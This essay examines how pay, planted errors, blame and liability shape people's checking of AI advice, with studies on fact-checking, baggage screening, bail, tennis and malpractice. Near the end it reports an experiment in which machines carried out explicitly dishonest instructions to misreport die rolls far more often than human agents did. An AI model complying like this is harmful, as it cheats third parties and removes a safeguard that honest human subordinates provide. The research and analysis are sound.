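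But the formula also assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. If someone wrongly believes that the AI is better than she is, she will accept its answer whatever the stakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and let participants decline any question. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong.

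In the third of their studies, which reminded people of these stakes at every question, the results were:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, with stakes | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, with stakes | 8% | 16% |

The stakes helped people who had the AI, partly because they consulted it less (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3). They still did much worse than people without it. At these rates, the average person with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents. Declining every question would have cost nothing. In an earlier study in the series, people with the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 even with money at stake, compared with 38 for those without it. Someone that confident has no reason to decline,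 so the penalty has little effect.

Feedback can correct such beliefs. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer, along with an AI assistant they had set to answer some of them incorrectly. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a group without the money or the feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong advice. The experiment didn't test the money and the feedback separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

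Paying for accuracy can also make people rely on an AI more. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with an algorithm's help. People followed the algorithm more when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed. Greiner and colleagues describe experiments from 1986 and 1990 with the opposite result, in which incentives seemed to make people put in unproductive effort of their own instead of using the algorithm. A bonus for accuracy encourages people to use whatever they think is most accurate, so it reduces overreliance only if they can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong.

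### When trying harder does not help

In some tasks, people can't tell when the AI's advice is wrong. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 85 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was wrong about half the time. Some had a bonus that shrank with every mistake, by 80 cents out of $2 on some reviews and by 10 cents out of $1 on others. People were right 49% of the time with the bonus and 48% without it, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Haduong and Smith conclude that people used the advice more appropriately when more was at stake, mainly because they more often switched to the AI's answer when it was right, but the effect sizes they report are tiny.

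*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that people followed more wrong AI advice when the stakes were higher. The 52 participants diagnosed a fictional disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. For one group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus would start to shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the other, it was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus would start to shrink below 90%. The second group also took longer over each picture when they had the AI's help, without becoming more accurate overall. Johnson suggests that people who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. The study is small, and it changed the bonus, the accuracy target and the severity of the disease together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

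*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a more generous bonus on a more realistic task. People checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences, all of which a fact-checking AI was unsure about. The bonus doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right.

| Help from the fact-checking AI | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
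| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The bonus also didn't reduce overreliance among people who saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdicts. People took longer with the bonus, so they were probably trying harder. The 80% target may have been part of the problem, because someone who expects to get two thirds right has little to gain from a slight improvement. Paying for each correct answer would avoid this.

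Jain and colleagues and Vasconcelos and colleagues both had more success when they changed what people saw. In the fact-checking study, showing people search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy by 6 points and did not significantly worsen their performance on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In the maze study, drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze reduced overreliance by more than the fifty-fold increase in pay did. When the route also changed colour where it went through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. In the formula, the drawing reduced λ, the effort of checking, instead of raising γ. Errors in real decisions are rarely as obvious as a line through a wall, but a lender, for example, could make checking easier by linking each figure in the AI's assessment to the bank statement it came from.

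These experiments differ in too many ways to establish how large a penalty has to be. The registered trial *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. In it, 400 people are due to count objects in images with advice from an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Everyone earns 25 cents for a correct answer, and the penalty for a wrong one is 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents. By the formula, the effort gap λ/(γ + β) should be 40% smaller at the highest penalty than at the lowest.

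### How researchers pay the people they study

If pay affects reliance, it also affects what experiments on human–AI decisions find. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies that recruited people through online platforms, most of them published by late 2023. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts.

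Participants on flat pay have no financial reason to check the AI's advice, so these studies may exaggerate how much people overrely on AI when accuracy matters to them. The studies may still be a fair guide to salaried employees, who also earn nothing extra for a correct decision, though employees have their careers and professional pride to consider.

Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers first decide what behaviour they want to encourage, then set the base pay, design the bonus, ask participants what they thought of it, and consider how it may have shaped the results. They apply these steps to a published study of trip planning that had paid 20 pence for each correct answer. They consider rewarding people for being right when the AI is wrong, but decide against it because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI, and such a bonus would push participants towards the behaviour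 the researchers wanted to observe.

An employer has no such reservation, since its bonus is meant to change behaviour. But this bonus can also reward people for overriding the AI blindly. Suppose an officer makes yes-or-no decisions and earns 6 pence for each correct one, or 12 if the AI was wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time and she knows nothing about the case, agreeing earns her 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 pence on average and disagreeing earns her 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 pence. She would earn more by always contradicting the AI whenever it is right less than two thirds of the time. With a more accurate AI, blind contradiction no longer pays, but she also has fewer mistakes to find, so the bonus for each one has to be larger to keep her looking.

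## Why does paying people to check an AI cost more as the AI improves?

When an AI rarely makes mistakes, an employee who earns a bonus for correct results gains little by checking its work, because nearly all the results will be correct anyway. The company therefore has to pay more to keep people alert as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the *human–AI contracting paradox* in 2025. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extended the argument to a wider range of pay schemes.

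Suppose the lender's AI copies figures from bank statements into loan files, and an employee checks each file. The AI makes an error in a file with probability *p*. The checker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs her *c*(*e*), and she catches an error, if there is one, with probability *q*(*e*). She never adds an error to a correct file, so the final file is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

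If the lender pays her a bonus *R* for each correct file, she chooses the effort that maximises

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))] − *c*(*e*)

A little more effort raises the chance of a correct file by *p* *q*′(*e*), so she stops where *R* *p* *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*). To get effort *e*, the lender therefore has to pay

*R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* *q*′(*e*))

which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

For example, let *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, in dollars. The lender wants the checker to catch half of the AI's errors, so *e* must be 0.5. That effort costs the checker 12.5 cents per file, and the bonus has to be 0.5/*p* dollars.

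| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct file | Average pay per file | Pay per error caught | Cost of her effort per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | $2.25 | $22.50 | $1.25 |
| 5% | $10 | $9.75 | $390 | $5 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 | $25 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 | $250 |

Nearly all of this money rewards her for the AI's work. At an error rate of 1%, a checker who did nothing would still collect $49.50 per file on average. Working as the lender wants would earn her only 25 cents more.

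### When is checking still worth its cost?

Suppose an uncaught error costs the lender $50. At an error rate of 1%, catching half of the errors saves the lender 25 cents per file and costs the checker 12.5 cents of effort, so the check is worth doing. But the lender won't pay a $49.75 bonus to save 25 cents. It would pay the bonus only if each uncaught error cost at least $9,950, whereas it would pay for the checker's effort alone if each uncaught error cost at least $25.

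A company may be right to check less as its AI improves, because the effort that creates the most value also decreases. In this example, that effort is *p* × 50, which falls from 0.5 at an error rate of 1% to 0.05 at 0.1%. The paradox causes a loss when an error is expensive enough to justify the effort but not the bonus.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three ways a company might respond. The company could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option resembles the deliberately unreliable AI of Athey and colleagues, but here the company would choose it because of the cost of the bonus.

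Bastani and Cachon recommend an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 files. If the errors could be anywhere, catching half of them costs almost $50,000 in bonuses. If all 10 are in a recognisable group of 50 files, such as those with handwritten statements, the error rate in that group is 20%. The lender can then offer $2.50 per correct file in that group and catch five errors for about $113. The AI is just as accurate overall, but someone has to know where it fails before the checking starts, and any errors outside the group will be missed.

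### How much depends on the way the lender pays?

The figures in the table assume that pay can't fall below zero. If it can, the lender could pay 37.5 cents per file and fine the checker $50 for each file that is still wrong. At an error rate of 1% and effort of 0.5, the fines average 25 cents per file, which leaves her 12.5 cents to cover her effort. The lender's average cost would be the same at any error rate, although the fine would have to grow as errors became rarer. Few employees would accept these terms. In 1,000 files she would expect to miss five errors and keep $125, but about 13% of the time she would miss eight or more and owe the lender money, even though she had worked as hard as the lender wanted.

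Yin and colleagues rule out such fines and assume the worker doesn't mind risk. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, average pay must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. Random spot checks don't help, because a lender that checks one file in ten has to make the bonus on each checked file ten times as large. They also prove that under any other rule based only on whether the final results are correct, average pay must grow at least as fast as log(1/*p*).

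The more general result is much weaker than it sounds. When the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, 1/*p* grows twentyfold but log(1/*p*) grows less than threefold. The proof also assumes that one pay rule must work at every error rate, but a lender that knows its AI's error rate can adapt the rule. At 1%, it could offer about $82 for a batch of 100 files if every file is right. The checker would again choose *e* = 0.5, and average pay would be about 50 cents per file instead of $50. At 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 files would keep the average at 50 cents. However, someone has to establish whether the whole batch is right, and a checker who does what the lender wants still loses the bonus about 39% of the time.

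The lender could also pay only for errors that the checker corrects. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because the payment depends on the AI's original answer as well as the final result. At an error rate of 1%, $50 per corrected error gives her the same incentive to work as $50 per correct file. But the lender pays it on only one file in 200, which averages 25 cents per file, and that average is the same at any error rate. The lender also has to verify only the changes she makes. Most of the cost in the table therefore comes from paying for files that the AI got right.

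This reward gets harder to use as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, the checker would earn $500 about once in 2,000 files, and she might lose interest long before that. The lender also wouldn't know how many errors she had missed, so it couldn't tell a careless checker from one with few errors to find.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose adding errors on purpose. With probability ρ, the system shows the checker an answer that the lender knows to be wrong, and she earns a bonus *b* if she corrects it. She has to decide how carefully to look before she knows whether the file contains a planted error. If she doesn't mind risk, she stops where

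ρ *b* *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The bonus needed no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the lender plants errors in 5% of files, a $10 bonus is enough to get *e* = 0.5. She then finds half of the planted errors, so the bonuses average 25 cents per file however good the AI is.

Planted errors also cost money, because someone has to prepare them and the checker's time on those files produces nothing useful. Suppose each one costs $2 to prepare. For every 100 files, five of which contain planted errors, the lender pays $25 in bonuses and $10 for preparation. At an error rate of 1%, the other 95 files contain about one real error, and the checker has an even chance of catching it. The lender therefore spends about $74 per real error caught, far less than $9,950. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the cost per error is still ten times higher, because the checker has to look through ten times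 as many files to find each one.

If a real error costs $50, even $74 is too much. The lender could instead plant errors in 1% of files and offer $25 for each one found, which would produce an effort of 0.25. It would then spend about $8 per 100 files to avoid about $12 of losses. A lender that uses planted errors therefore has to decide how much checking it needs as well as how to pay for it.

The scheme fails completely if the checker can recognise planted errors before putting in any effort, because she will then check only those files. If she can recognise some of them, her effort on an ordinary file depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If the bonus is $10 and she thinks the chance is 2%, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

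Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors look natural. The lender can alter the AI's answers, which is easy to do in large numbers. But a changed figure may be so close to the original that a careful checker reasonably accepts it, or so far off that anyone would notice. Alternatively, the lender can reuse real AI mistakes that people later corrected. These look natural, but a good AI leaves few to reuse, and an older version's mistakes may differ from the current one's. The lender must also ensure that a planted error the checker misses never reaches a customer's real file.

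Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations that used survey and protein data. It cost roughly 70–80% less than the alternatives for equally precise statistical estimates. A formula determined how the simulated workers responded to the bonus, even in a version where they responded more weakly than the designer expected, so the simulations can't show whether real people would respond that way. The published algorithm also leaves the expected bonuses out of its cost per case. If the simulations did the same, they overstate the savings.

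### False threats at airports

Airports have planted errors in real work for years. In *threat image projection*, a computer adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the security officer has to spot it. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the American airport security agency uses these images to keep officers attentive and to measure their performance. Officers who find less than a target percentage of the images in a month must attend extra training. At many European airports, officers who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

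Neither arrangement pays a bonus for finding the images, so airports provide better evidence about planting errors than about paying people to find them. They also show how hard it is to make planted errors look natural. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers at a European airport rated 600 of the images and judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others showed a gun lying on a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The officers found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

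Officers at this airport found 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the officers would probably find fewer real ones, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of 95% for airport screeners, from undercover tests in the United States in 2015. Those tests also covered equipment and procedures, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, an employer shouldn't read a score on planted errors as the share of real errors its staff catch. The score is more useful for comparing employees, since officers who find more planted threats also do better on a separate certification test.

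More of the threats could go in bags, where they look natural, but Riz à Porta and colleagues advise keeping some in the trays because officers might otherwise stop looking there. Similarly, a lender that planted only wrong income figures would teach its staff to check income and skip the rest.

The employer also has to collect the results. GAO found that in every year it examined, software problems had kept some American airports from sending their scores to the national database. The agency has since fixed this.

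### Why rare errors are hard to find

In the model, a given amount of effort catches the same share of errors however rare they are. Experiments on visual search suggest that this assumption is too optimistic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searching simulated X-rays of luggage missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. If checking an AI's work is similar, improving the AI makes each remaining error harder to notice, in addition to raising the cost of paying people to find it.

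Planted errors might help with both problems. Chen and Howe asked people to find a letter T hidden in noisy images, as a stand-in for a tumour in a breast scan. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained one. In one condition, two people searched each image independently. In the other, one person searched each image, but the researchers added enough images with known targets to raise the share containing a T to 44%. People in this second condition searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image was empty, compared with 13.5 seconds in the first. They earned a flat hourly rate, so the planted targets seem to have made them look harder without any bonus.

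They appeared to find more of the targets but also to raise more false alarms, and it wasn't clear that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. A second experiment, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, gave similar results. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. For a lender, more false alarms may be acceptable if each one only leads to a second look at a bank statement, but not if checkers change correct figures to wrong ones.

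Earlier experiments that Chen and Howe review suggest that planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones and keep appearing. Adding frequent targets helped people find rare ones only when both were of the same kind. For example, people found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently, but a frequent water bottle didn't help them find a gun. Short bursts of frequent targets also helped, but the effect faded within a few dozen images. Planting one dangerous command per session, as Anthropic did in its test of human approvals, can therefore measure people's attention but probably can't maintain it.

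Money also helps people find rare errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal. But how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the size of its reward, so planting errors may work better than simply offering a large reward for catching the AI's rare real ones.

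### When people choose how much to hand over

So far, the AI has done every file and the employee has only checked. Many employees can also choose whether to use the AI at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model someone who chooses the probability *d* of handing a task to the AI and the effort *s* she spends on checking what comes back. She succeeds alone with probability *p*<sub>w</sub>, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>. If the AI is wrong, she notices with probability φ(*s*) and redoes the task herself. The task therefore succeeds with probability

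(1 − *d*)*p*<sub>w</sub> + *d*[*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)φ(*s*)*p*<sub>w</sub>]

For any amount of checking, both her chance of success and her costs change linearly with *d*, so she does best at one extreme, handing over everything or nothing. She therefore works alone, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks.

In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so she loses an average of 0.1 × (8 + 6) = 1.4. If doing the task herself takes more than 1.4 of effort and she is poor at checking, she hands it over unchecked. Her employer has more at stake, so it loses an average of 2.6 and recovers little of that from the saved effort.

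The table applies their numbers to four employees. With maximum effort, a poor checker would notice 17% of the AI's errors and a good one 67%. The employer's value accounts for the 30% of the employee's effort cost that the employer bears.

| Effort to do the task alone | Skill at checking | What she does with AI | Success rate with AI | Value to employer, before → after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
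| 1.39 | Poor | Works alone | 75% | 7.1 → 7.1 |
| 1.41 | Poor | Delegates, doesn't check | 65% | 7.1 → 4.9 |
| 2 | Poor | Delegates, doesn't check | 65% | 6.9 → 4.9 |
| 2 | Good | Delegates and checks | 80% | 6.9 → 8.6 |

The employees in the top two rows are almost identical, and their results would be indistinguishable without AI, but with AI one succeeds ten percentage points less often than the other. Both are acting sensibly, and neither overestimates the AI. The two slower employees were equally valuable before AI, but the good checker is now worth far more to the employer.

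A better AI can make this worse. In one example, an employee is poor at checking but needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task herself. When the AI's success rate is 65%, she works alone and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI's rate rises to 70%, she delegates without checking, so her success rate falls to 70% and her value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2. This can happen only while the AI is worse at the task than she is. Once it is at least as good, delegating no longer lowers the success rate, so the problem should disappear from many routine tasks as AI improves.

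The sudden switch also depends on the straight line. Huang and colleagues show that if delegation has an extra cost that rises ever faster as she delegates more, she shifts to the AI gradually, though unchecked delegation can still hurt the employer. If she overestimates the AI, she delegates too much in more situations.

Data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays illustrate how to fit the model. She matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases when she worked alone. With the AI, she did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. Fitted to these figures, the model implies that she put about 90% of the maximum effort into checking but noticed only about 9% of the AI's errors. However, the two-case difference between her results with and without the AI could easily be chance, and the model assumes that she handed every case to the AI, which is only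 a guess about how she worked.

An employer that can observe checking could pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more people to check and reduce the harm from delegation. The rewards help much less when someone is bad at checking. If the employer paid the poor checker in the third row half the cost of her checking effort, her success rate would rise only from 65% to about 67%. Checking is also easy to fake. An employee can open a bank statement without reading it, just as someone offered a bonus for independent answers can copy the AI's.

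A score on planted errors is harder to fake, but a low one has two possible explanations. The employee may be looking carefully but failing to recognise the errors, in which case she needs training or different work. Or she may not be looking, in which case a bonus could help. An employer could find out which by offering a larger bonus for a few weeks and seeing whether her score rises.

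## How do blame and liability change the way people use AI advice?

An employee who wrongly overrules an AI may be investigated, sued or fired, and a bonus of a few dollars per file does little to offset that risk. If she follows the AI and the result is just as bad, she can say she did what the system recommended. She therefore has a reason to accept advice she doubts, even when checking it would take no effort.

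McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this difference in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The principal and the decision-maker want the same thing, except that the decision-maker suffers an extra penalty when she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty may come from audits or malpractice suits. It may also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and the recommendation can become the baseline for what counts as a loss.

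### How sure does someone have to be to override?

Suppose the lender loses 1 from every mistake. The officer also loses 1 if she followed the AI, but 1.5 if she decided alone. The AI is right 80% of the time, and she must choose in advance whether to leave a case to it or decide alone. If she leaves the case to the AI, her average loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. To do at least as well alone, she must be right at least 86.7% of the time, because 0.133 × 1.5 = 0.2. An officer who is right 85% of the time would therefore leave the case to a less accurate AI.

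More often, she sees the AI's answer first and disagrees with it. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Let *q* be the probability that she is right, given the AI's answer. Her expected penalty is (1 − *q*) × 1.5 if she overrides the AI and *q* × 1 if she follows it, so she overrides only if *q* is at least 60%. The lender would want her to override once *q* reaches 50%.

Her own evidence has to be much stronger than 60%, because the AI's answer counts against it. An AI that is right 80% of the time puts the odds at 4 to 1 against her. To reach odds of 1.5 to 1 in her favour, she needs evidence worth 6 to 1, which means evidence that is right 85.7% of the time. Without the extra blame, 80% would be enough. (This assumes that her evidence is independent of the AI's and that both answers were equally likely to begin with.)

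In lending, blame falls mostly on loans that default rather than on refusals of good borrowers. With the earlier figures of 10,000 gained on a good loan and 50,000 lost on a bad one, the lender wants to lend when the risk of default is below about 17%. Suppose the AI recommends refusing the baker, and a default after an override would do the officer as much harm as another 40,000 of losses. She will then lend only if she puts the risk below 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 50,000 + 40,000) = 10%. If the AI recommends lending and she refuses, nobody will learn whether the baker would have repaid, so she won't be blamed for that override. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the same imbalance for judges who jail a harmless defendant and managers who pass over a good applicant.

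### When withholding a recommendation helps

If the blame is heavy enough, a recommendation can be worse than none. Let *a* be how often the AI is right, *h* how often the officer's own evidence is right, and *k* how many times more a mistake costs her after an override. When she disagrees with the AI, she overrides it only if

*h*/(1 − *h*) ≥ *k* × *a*/(1 − *a*)

If this condition fails, she always ends up with the AI's answer and is right with probability *a*. If she never sees the recommendation, she is right with probability *h*. The lender should therefore withhold the recommendation when

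*a*/(1 − *a*) < *h*/(1 − *h*) < *k* × *a*/(1 − *a*)

With *k* = 1.5 and an AI that is right 80% of the time, officers who are right between 80% and 85.7% of the time are better than the AI, but not by enough to risk the blame for overriding it. If a mistake after an override is nine times as bad for the officer as a mistake after following the AI, the upper limit rises to 97.3%.

The lender can apply the same rule to individual cases. An officer whose evidence is right 70% of the time should see only recommendations that are at least 70% likely to be right. With *k* = 1.5, the harmful recommendations are those with a chance of being right between about 61% and 70%, because she would override any below 61%.

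McLaughlin and Spiess also recommend withholding advice when the AI is unsure. They prove that an AI with this option can always be set up so that the person and the AI together do at least as well as either alone. The proof assumes that people interpret the AI's advice correctly and that nobody is blamed for a decision made without a recommendation. The first assumption often failed in the experiments described earlier. The second may fail too if officers learn that a missing recommendation usually means the case is doubtful.

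Alternatively, the lender can lower *k*. A lender that investigates bad loans only when an officer has overridden the AI creates the penalty itself. If it examined bad loans made on the AI's advice just as strictly, *k* would be 1, and it could let its officers see every recommendation. This works for blame inside the company, but the lender has less control over blame from voters, courts and newspapers.

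### Judges and the cover of a recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. Starting in June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The algorithm stayed the same, and judges had already been using its risk levels in about 80% of cases, so the recommendation usually gave them no new information about the defendant.

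Even so, these lenient decisions became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the increase may have come from the law now requiring judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

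Albright's explanation is that judges get blamed when someone they release commits a crime, while nobody can tell how a detained defendant would have behaved. The recommendation lets judges pass some of that blame to the legislature. They probably weren't following it to save effort, because they could override it by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". However, the recommendation came from a law, so some judges may instead have concluded that the state wanted more leniency and that they ought to comply.

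Blame can also make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines judges running for re-election in competitive partisan races. Just before the election, they became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny did not clearly improve their decisions, since defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

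### Umpires and the fear of an argument

An AI can also review a decision after a person has made it. From 2006, tennis players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, overturn it in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' first calls in 109 matches before this change with those in 589 matches after it. The researchers could check every call because Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both periods.

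Umpires began to call more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called "out" fell 4.1 points.

Overturning a wrong "in" call usually settles the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. Near the line, players got 34% of wrong "in" calls overturned but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Umpires had moved towards wrong "in" calls even though these were more likely to be overturned, which suggests that they cared more about avoiding arguments than avoiding corrections.

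There was no sign that umpires became careless because Hawk-Eye could correct them. Their overall error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. The shift between the two kinds of mistake is also somewhat uncertain, because it comes from comparing different tournaments. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

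A lender whose AI reviews its officers' decisions could see a similar change. An officer would rather phone the baker with good news after a reversed refusal than break a promise after a reversed approval. Officers would then have a reason to refuse doubtful applications, and the lender would have to count those lost loans against the review. Almog and colleagues make this calculation for tennis and find that, if both mistakes are equally bad, the umpires' reaction makes the review worth about 32% more than their old error rates would suggest. If a wrong "in" call that stands does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, their reaction makes the review worth less than those rates would suggest.

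### Doctors, juries and AI advice

In several experiments, members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a doctor had AI advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one of the two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
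|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who missed the bleeding when the AI had caught it was about 1.5 times as likely to lose the lawsuit as one who missed it when the AI did too, so a *k* of 1.5 is plausible. Nobody sues over a scan that turns out to be clear, so a radiologist worried about a lawsuit will order a follow-up whenever the AI flags a scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on the research, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and further tests.

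How much a radiologist is blamed depends partly on whether he or she reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a later experiment with the same case, 282 mock jurors read that the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had not. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% thought he or she had failed in his or her duty. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, only 53% thought so. That is close to the 56% in the case without AI, so forming an independent view first may remove most of the added blame for disagreeing with the AI. But the hospital has to pay for the second reading.

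Doctors might also be afraid to follow an AI's unusual recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,808 people, including 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American malpractice cases often go to juries. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

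| Ratings by American adults | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised the rating by 0.42 points regardless of the dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points regardless of whether the doctor followed the AI. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so the doctor had no clear legal reason to accept or reject the advice. German physicians also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03).

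All these participants judged short written cases, and there are few real verdicts to compare with their judgments. Guha and Mello reviewed 803 American court cases and based their analysis on 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. For now, doctors are responding mostly to what they think a court might do. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about having to document whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. A lender that asks its officers for reasons only when they override the AI may create the same worry.

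### Handing the dishonest part to a machine

Blame also affects what people ask an AI to do for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used tasks in which people could earn more by cheating. In one, they earned more by reporting a higher die roll than they saw, and some had a machine report for them.

People requested more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. Some could choose the data that trained the machine, including inflated reports. Others could set a general goal, such as putting profit ahead of honesty. Both methods increased cheating, whether people had chosen to use the machine or been told to. Participants could also write instructions in their own words. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the machine to do what it thought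 was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

When people wrote fully dishonest instructions, machines carried them out far more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A company that replaces human subordinates with software may therefore lose a safeguard, because some people refuse to cheat when told to.

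A vague goal may appeal to people because it protects their reputation or lets them keep thinking of themselves as honest. In a company, reputation probably matters more. A manager who tells an AI agent to "get approvals up" has not told it to leave the baker's overdraft out of her file, and can say so if the agent does. The company can remove this advantage by holding whoever sets the goal responsible for how the agent reaches it.

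### Who should pay for a mistake?

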